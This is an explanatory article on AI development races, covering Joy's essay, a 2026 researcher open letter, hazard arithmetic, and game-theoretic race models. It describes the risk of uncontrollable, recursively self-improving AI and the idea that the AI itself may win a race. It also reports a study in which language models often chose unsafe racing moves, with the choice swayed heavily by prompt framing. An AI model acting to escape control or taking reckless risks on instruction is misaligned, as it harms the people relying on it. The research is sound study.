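# Would safety concerns slow a race toward a transformative technology, and is rapid change itself a catastrophic risk?

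## What is being claimed about races, speed and foresight?

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Over the past eighty years, people have said this of nuclear energy, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and they now say it mostly of artificial intelligence (AI). When several companies or states try to build such a technology, they may end up in a race, where arriving first brings a large advantage. If the technology is also dangerous, the competitors have reason both to hurry and to be careful.

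People discussing this situation often make three claims together, but each could be true or false without the others.

- The race claim is that competitors who fear a disaster will advance noticeably more slowly than they would with a technology they thought harmless. It is false if developers who sincerely expect danger keep to the pace they would have chosen anyway.
- The speed claim is that the same inventions do more harm when they arrive within ten years than when they arrive over a hundred, because laws, defences and understanding take time to build. It is false if the danger depends only on which inventions arrive, or if a quick passage spares people more danger than it causes.
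- The foresight claim is that the gravest dangers of a new technology are often missing from the lists that experts draw up beforehand. It is false if people usually did name the main danger in time, and the trouble lay in what they did next.

### From Joy's essay to the 2026 letter

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, discussed races, speed and foresight together in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he thought posed a different kind of threat from nuclear weapons. Their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread without limit. The technologies also needed no rare materials or large plants, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction.

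Joy took his main lesson from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its scientists started work because Hitler might get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed to momentum. They also went ahead with the first test despite knowing of possible dangers, and he saw the developers of his own day pressing on in the same way. He therefore doubted that safety concerns would slow a race, since fear alone had not slowed the people he described. He thought an arms race over the new technologies was perhaps the greatest risk of all, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. He also took the project as a warning that events can move too fast and that inventors are often shocked by what their inventions do.

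His remedy was "relinquishment", giving up certain lines of research, with inspections to check that everyone complied. He pointed to the United States, which had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries, as proof that restraint was possible. He admitted that inspection would be harder for technologies with a commercial market. He also thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers (machines that build objects molecule by molecule) was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one.

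The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He said these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

Soon afterwards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* that people normally manage danger by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and learning from it, a method that fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn. Much like Kurzweil, he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that vaccines, for example, come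 before new biological weapons.

By July 2026 the people building the technology were making similar arguments in public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an open letter from employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and eventually 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

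The signatories mainly worry about the automation of AI research. AI systems could help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. This process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could make capability grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. They want an international effort because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

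The signatories' personal comments differ. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that AI may progress far more quickly than societies and states can adapt. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan could work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The signatories' account of the pressure is worth taking seriously because they know it at first hand, but it is also convenient for their employers, since it gives each of them a reason to carry on until somebody else acts.

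### Whether fear slows a race

The argument that fear does slow a race begins with the danger to the developers themselves. Unlike an ordinary weapon, which harms the enemy, an AI system that nobody can control would harm its makers too. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that a developer who thought such a system almost certain to kill everyone would have no reason to race a rival to build it, since nobody gains by destroying the world first. Grace compared this with the way the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, simply because people know it is a bad idea.

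Grace also expected public disapproval to help, because it affects which jobs people take, what companies allow and which laws parliaments pass. Several countries can adopt similar rules without a central agreement, because they have similar reasons to be afraid. She cited human cloning and nuclear energy as valuable technologies that caution had held back. She also cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, so the fear was not confined to people outside the field.

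Others argue that developers who slow down will be overtaken. Grace reported one version of this objection from the writer Scott Alexander, who argued that campaigners for caution have the most influence over the most careful companies, and more over the United States than over its rivals. If they succeed, on this view, less careful developers will take the lead. Governments may reason in the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

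Much of the disagreement depends on how likely the developers think disaster is. Grace's comparison with eating sand fits a developer who expects near-certain death, and she accepted that few people are so pessimistic. If the chance of disaster is low enough, the contest becomes an ordinary arms race again, in which each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. A 5 to 10 percent chance is frightening but far from certainty. How low the chance must be also depends on how much each competitor would mind a rival winning safely, which is one of the quantities that formal race models try to capture.

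Developers can also be afraid without slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands what is at stake. The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Such statements show that the fear exists, but only developers' conduct, such as the pauses some made in 2026, can show whether it changes the pace.

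### How speed and surprise are connected

The speed claim comes in a weaker and a stronger form. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued for the weaker one, that fast progress would bring difficulties of its own. They did not argue that it would be worse overall than slow progress. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If every process in society sped up equally, they noted, the same events would happen sooner. But people cannot think, talk and learn ten times faster, and many institutions work to fixed timetables, so decisions would become worse.

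Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) goes further, arguing that the main risk from AI is the collapse of states and social order when 5,000 years of economic history are squeezed into a couple of months. No society has experienced such rapid change, so the forecast rests on reasoning alone. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* makes the more modest claim that the pace of technological change already makes it harder for those who govern risk to keep up.

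One can also reject the premise that change will be rapid. When Joy described his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. If he is right about the pace, the claim that rapid change is itself a catastrophic risk may be true but would not apply to these changes.

Experts can miss a real danger, predict one without preventing it, or fear one that does not exist. Joy's examples of surprises were antibiotics, whose overuse produced resistant bacteria, and DDT, which produced resistant mosquitoes. He thought such surprises were common because complex systems have many interacting parts. Bostrom described Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. He included "something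 unforeseen" as a separate entry in his list of risks because he thought it would be foolish to assume that people had already imagined everything. He also observed that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, which turned out to be physically impossible.

The three claims are connected because competition sets the pace of development, and that pace determines how much people can learn about a technology before it can do irreversible damage. Suppose that serious faults in a new machine show up after about a year of wide use. If a new generation appears every four years, engineers have three years to study the faults before the next release. If competition brings a new generation every three months, the fourth successor is ready by the time the first machine's faults appear.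 For most products, this means recalls and repairs. But if one of those later generations can do irreversible damage, the lessons from the first come too late to prevent it.

The argument fails if any of its parts fails. If experts could name the dangers beforehand, competitors could agree on precautions before they started, and speed would matter much less. If competitors could easily slow down whenever something surprised them, an unforeseen danger would only delay them. Waiting for experience also has a drawback, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma: a technology that was easy to control at first is hard to control by the time its effects are known.

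### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe is a disaster that does grave damage across much of the world, such as a world war or a severe pandemic. Humanity has recovered from such events before. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could never recover.

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent loss of most of its potential. He lists four kinds of outcome. Humanity could die out early. It could survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could achieve. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. Or it could reach maturity without such flaws and then ruin its prospects.

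The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why such a catastrophe can't be defined simply as extinction. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

Bostrom illustrates the difference in scale with a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger gap between peace and the first war. He thought the gap between the two wars was larger, because the second also prevents all later generations from existing. That ranking depends on the view that future people's lives count as much as present ones and that their worth adds up. Bostrom adopts this view as a simplifying assumption and acknowledges that moral theories conflict.

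Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, so a permanent worldwide halt to technological progress would itself be one. On his terms, it makes sense to argue for delay or against particular inventions, but not for ending technological progress altogether.

The two terms also require different evidence. Rapid change might well cause wars or famines that humanity survives. Someone who claims that it threatens humanity's whole future must also show why humanity would not recover.

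### Measuring danger over time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. The probability that the disaster happens within the period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a first disaster can happen in a given month only if none has happened before. Over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent, so a small monthly risk can become large if it lasts.

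The same arithmetic applies to speed. Six months at 2 percent a month also give a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so getting through a dangerous period in half the time does not reduce the total risk if haste doubles the monthly risk. The rates in these examples are invented. Nobody can find the true rate of a disaster that has never happened by counting past cases, so any figure is a judgement about the evidence available at the time.

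Dangers also differ in their source. A state hazard accumulates for as long as a given level of technology is in use. If a household has a faulty gas heater, every night brings a small chance of carbon monoxide poisoning, and two winters are roughly twice as dangerous as one. A step hazard, sometimes called transition risk, comes from moving to a new level of technology. When the household replaces the heater, the fitter may leave a leaking joint. This danger comes from the replacement itself, so putting it off for a month reduces the danger only if the household uses the month to find a better fitter.

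EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though some mentions of it are older. A state hazard is a reason to move on soon, because the risk accumulates over time. The chance of an asteroid collision by 2030, for example, is higher than the chance of one by 2029, and it keeps rising until somebody can deflect asteroids. A step hazard gives no general reason to wait or to hurry, since whether waiting helps depends on what people do with the time. The same page gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step hazard. In practice, a step can take years, and a state hazard can build up in the meantime.

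## Why do competitors cut safety when all of them fear a disaster?

Competitors who all fear a disaster may still cut safety because each of them also fears losing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of how the two fears combine. They had AI in mind, but the model also fits races for other dangerous technologies. Other researchers have since changed its assumptions and tested similar races with paid volunteers and language models.

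### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its skill and resources and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds its AI first.

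For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. In this example, the winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of working as intended and an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The loser's precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI matters.

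Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. All the teams know the odds and want to avoid a disaster, so neither ignorance nor indifference would explain a decision to cut safety.

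### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows both teams' capabilities. The stronger team is the leader, the weaker team is the laggard, and the difference between their capabilities is the lead, d. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard has two options.

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s × (1 − e) to the laggard.
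- It can overtake the leader. To get the higher score, it must choose a safety level below s − d, so this option is worth slightly less than s − d.

Overtaking does not pay as long as s − d ≤ s × (1 − e). This simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it chooses a safety level above d/e, the laggard will overtake it. It therefore chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1. The laggard stays just behind, ready to win if the leader takes any more care. Neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The probability of disaster is 1 − d/e.

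With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (1), the leader's safety is 0.3/1 = 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

Both teams would often be better off if they both took full precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would still win by 0.3, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader instead of 0.6, and 0.5 to the laggard instead of 0.3. But once the leader is fully safe, the laggard can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, and that win would be worth almost 0.7 to it. The leader has to cut safety to remove this temptation, even though the two teams agree completely about the danger.

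### More teams, more enmity and more knowledge

The result also depends on µ, the range of capabilities. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equal, and in equilibrium they take no precautions.

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

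If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But its AI is slightly less safe in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being careless.

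The paper also models a race in which each team knows only its own capability. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
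| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the danger, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With a µ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

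Knowledge of capabilities can raise the danger because closely matched teams learn that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Teams without this knowledge must weigh a certain loss of safety against a small average gain in their chance of winning. When two such teams compete with a µ of 2, the gain is too small to justify any cut, so they take full precautions. Once they learn their capabilities, some pairs find that they are nearly level and start to cut safety.

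The risk of disaster is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know some or all of them. But publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both teams know both capabilities.

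The authors suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. They acknowledged that secrecy, which lowers the danger in much of the model, could make trust harder to build.

### Races in which luck matters

In this model, a team with even a slightly higher score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows for luck and calls a race more decisive if a small advantage in performance gives a larger chance of winning. It finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

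They also found that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn they are close compete harder. In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager simulated two teams with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was below that. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time. The warning about knowledge therefore applies mainly to races that small advantages can decide.

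The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Letting the loser cause one too raises the danger, because losers are often weaker teams that have cut more corners, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. In one case, neither team knows either team's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and the loser's choices account for half the risk. Teams that would have cut safety anyway then choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

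### Laggards, leaders and the option to wait

The teams in the original model choose only once, but real developers can wait, learn and decide again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose repeatedly. Each state's knowledge of the technology can rise through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk.

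If enmity between the two states is low enough, both can wait until one has mastered the technology, and no disaster happens. This result is a best case, because the model sometimes has several equilibria and the authors focused on the least dangerous one.

When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard does not deploy unless it catches up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard gambles on a version it barely understands. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

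The authors compare the laggard to a runner. One who is far behind gives up, one who is level may not risk being caught cheating, but one who is slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win. The leader may then rush too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In the two-team model with public capabilities, a large lead always makes the leader safer, but here it can make the race more dangerous.

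Safety research can also backfire. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version before mastering it if each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both states use it at every stage. Research that lowers the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states start using the version before they have mastered it. Further improvements reduce the danger again.

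Lower enmity never increased the danger in this model. The authors assumed that states respond only to current levels of knowledge, so a state cannot punish a rival for past recklessness, although it can in some other models of repeated races.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

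Players also earned points each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, a player earned 1.0 for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, a player earned 0.6 for Safe and 2.0 for Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 more points whatever the rival did, and moved the player half a step further.

The risk came only at the end of the race, when the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The loser did not face this risk.

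The following table gives a player's average total for a whole race.

| The player's choices and the rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, both players do much better if both are always Safe. If the only strategies were always Safe and always Unsafe, each player would do best by copying the other, so a player who trusted the rival to be safe would have no reason to race. But each player has a reason to choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, because this beats a rival who is always Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback is then less than 7 percent,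 and the player averages about 103 points in total.

Players did not choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and the groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups. Players therefore responded somewhat to the size of the risk, but not to the increase from 60 to 90 percent. Contrary to another prediction, people who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often.

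The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

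The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left first-round choices out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

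Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the disasters in the theoretical models harm everyone. The results are consistent with one competitor's carelessness making others careless, but they are weak evidence about companies that risk far more than £2.

### The same race with language models

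The next month, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. It was 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56 percent for humans, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Google models.

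Play differed even where the averages were similar. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Claude Opus 5 responded much more strongly to danger than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers described a model's company as run by a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

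Some models may not have followed the game. The researchers tested this in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it the consequences of each move, it chose Unsafe 61 percent of the time, up from 52 percent.

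They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew, but the payoffs also changed, so the races don't isolate the effect of adding teams and can't properly test the prediction that more teams bring more danger. The results are better evidence about particular models and prompts than about how competition affects safety.

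### Does safety always cost speed?

In the original model, every increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. Some real precautions, such as testing a system for an extra six months, do delay its release, but others, such as finding out why a system ignores its instructions, may make it both safer and more useful. Stafford and colleagues accepted that the design giving a state the greatest advantage can also be the safest in some respects. They claimed only that serious conflicts between safety and advantage are common enough to be worth studying.

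Suppose that, in the two-team model, the first 0.4 of safety doesn't slow a team down but the rest does. Both teams then take those first precautions, since skipping them would gain no speed. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can add another 0.3 of safety and still stay ahead, which brings its safety to 0.7. With full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 70 percent to 30 percent. Competition now discourages only the precautions that slow a team down, so its effect on safety depends on how many of the important precautions do.

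### When the technology itself may win

In all these models, a winner who has cut corners still has some chance of enjoying the prize. Katja Grace, who argued that nobody gains by destroying the world first, questioned this assumption in an essay for *Time*. She wrote that the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself, so a developer may lose by rushing.

She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person thinks that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint anyway, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob.

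The original model can express part of Grace's argument. If enmity is 0.5 and a rival's AI has a 60 percent chance of working, letting the rival win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Overtaking is then worthwhile only if the team's own rushed AI has more than a 30 percent chance of working. A team that puts this chance at 10 percent should stay behind, even if that means losing. But with full enmity, letting the rival win is worth nothing, so any chance of success is a reason to rush. Her argument is therefore strongest for competitors who expect a rushed system to fail and who could live with a rival's safe victory.

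A competitor that fears disaster can still rush if it thinks its rival is more careless. The original model leaves this out because its teams agree about the odds. Suppose instead that each of two teams thinks its own rushed AI has a 40 percent chance of working and its rival's only 10 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, each team values letting the other win at 0.05 and overtaking at up to 0.4, so both rush, even though at least one of them is wrong about who is more careful.

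Grace listed other factors that would change the game, such as how much safer a slower pace is, how far one developer's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She also pointed out that developers' interests differ from everyone else's. Most people may care little whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune may care a great deal. In the model's terms, developers feel more enmity than the public does, so they may accept risks that most people would refuse. But unlike the teams in the original model, real competitors can talk to each other, make commitments, check whether others keep them, and ask governments for rules.

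## Can rivals slow down without an agreement?

Real developers can watch and respond to their rivals, unlike the teams in the original race model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If both men meant it, each company would willingly slow down once it saw the other do so.

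In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) began from these remarks and asked how far two firms would push a dangerous technology if the only constraint on each was what it could see the other doing.

### How far two watchful rivals go

The two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped can never start again. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Disaster can strike only while the frontier, meaning the better of the two technologies, is advancing, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning from what they have built without further risk.

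A further step raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. The firm therefore stops when the percentage gain falls to the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster from that step. If that chance is 5 percent, the firm takes a step that would add 8 percent to profits but not one that would add only 4 percent.

For example, suppose the hazard rate is always 0.05 and the proportional gain from a further advance is (0.2 + 0.02y)/(1 + x), where x is the firm's own level and y is its rival's. The gain shrinks as x rises because the most profitable improvements come first. It grows with y because an improvement matters more to customers who have a good alternative.

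A monopolist has no rival, so y is 0. It stops when 0.2/(1 + x) = 0.05, which gives x = 3. For two firms that are level, x = y, and the gain falls to the hazard rate when (0.2 + 0.02x)/(1 + x) = 0.05, which gives x = 5. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between these two points.

The race cannot end below 3 or go beyond 5. Below 3, the last firm still advancing has at least as much to gain from another step as a monopolist would. At 5, a firm can stop because it knows its rival will see that it has stopped, find another step no longer worth the risk, and stop too.

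If one firm stops earlier, at level y, the other's best choice is to continue alone to 3 + 0.4y. A firm that stops at 2 can therefore expect its rival to continue to 3.8. The firms cannot both plan to stop at 4, because each would do better to continue to 4.6 once the other had stopped. They either stop together at 5 or stop at different levels, in which case the frontier is below 5.

The upper limit depends heavily on how much a rival's progress strengthens a firm's own incentive, which the formula sets at 0.02. At 0, rivals would go no further than a monopolist. At 0.04, the limit would rise from 5 to 15, and at 0.05 there would be no limit.

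A monopolist's stopping point is also unsafe. Reaching level 3 brings a cumulative hazard of 0.15, or a 14 percent chance of disaster, and reaching level 5 brings a 22 percent chance. The firms accept these risks for profit.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that has stopped loses ground, and its rival's progress keeps both in danger. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, even though it makes disaster certain eventually and both firms would prefer to stop together.

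In the paper's numerical example, the hazard rate is 1, so if the race continues, a disaster comes after one unit of time on average. Measured in units of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth about 1.2. Stopping without the rival ever finding out is worth about 0.7.

With these numbers, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. When the average delay is 15 units, the rival has about a one in sixteen chance of hearing the news before disaster strikes. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even this small chance can justify stopping first. Slow news alone is therefore a fairly weak obstacle to stopping in this example. Even when news is slow enough to keep a race going forever, two firms that expect each other to stop immediately can still both stop.

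When news travels faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each wants the other to stop first and may hold out for a while. Fast news keeps this wait short, because outlasting a rival brings only the small lead a firm can gain before it hears the news. Under some further conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot beyond the competitive limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

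### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next assumed that the rival might be one that never stops, whatever it sees. A firm that stops while such a rival continues gives up its profits and gains no safety.

In the same example with an average delay of 2 units of time, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be sensible.

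- Below about 9 percent, sensible firms never stop in any equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, they may all stop at once or never stop, depending on what they expect of each other. Neither is willing to go first.
- Above about 17 percent, going first can be worthwhile, and two sensible firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks the other is as likely to be sensible as not, the chance that two sensible firms never stop is at most about 4 percent.

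These thresholds are low because, in the example, disaster comes quickly and stopping together is worth a lot. If the danger were smaller or the gains from advancing were larger, the firms would need more trust.

When trust is low, better monitoring can keep rivals from stopping. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is sensible. If a firm takes 3 units of time on average to see whether its rival has stopped, both can stop immediately, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If the delay falls to 1 unit, waiting is safe enough that both firms prefer it, so neither stops. If the delay falls to half a unit, a firm that stops first can expect a sensible rival to follow quickly, so stopping becomes possible again.

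Monitoring cannot replace trust entirely. In the example, firms that each put the chance below about 5 percent race forever, even if each would know immediately if another stopped.

### Keeping pace with safety

In this model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh noted that if the danger persisted after a stop, a firm would care only about how much the next step added to it. No firm would then ever stop in the worked case above, where the hazard rate is always 0.05, because stopping would not lower the risk. A uniformly higher hazard would prolong the race, since firms likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

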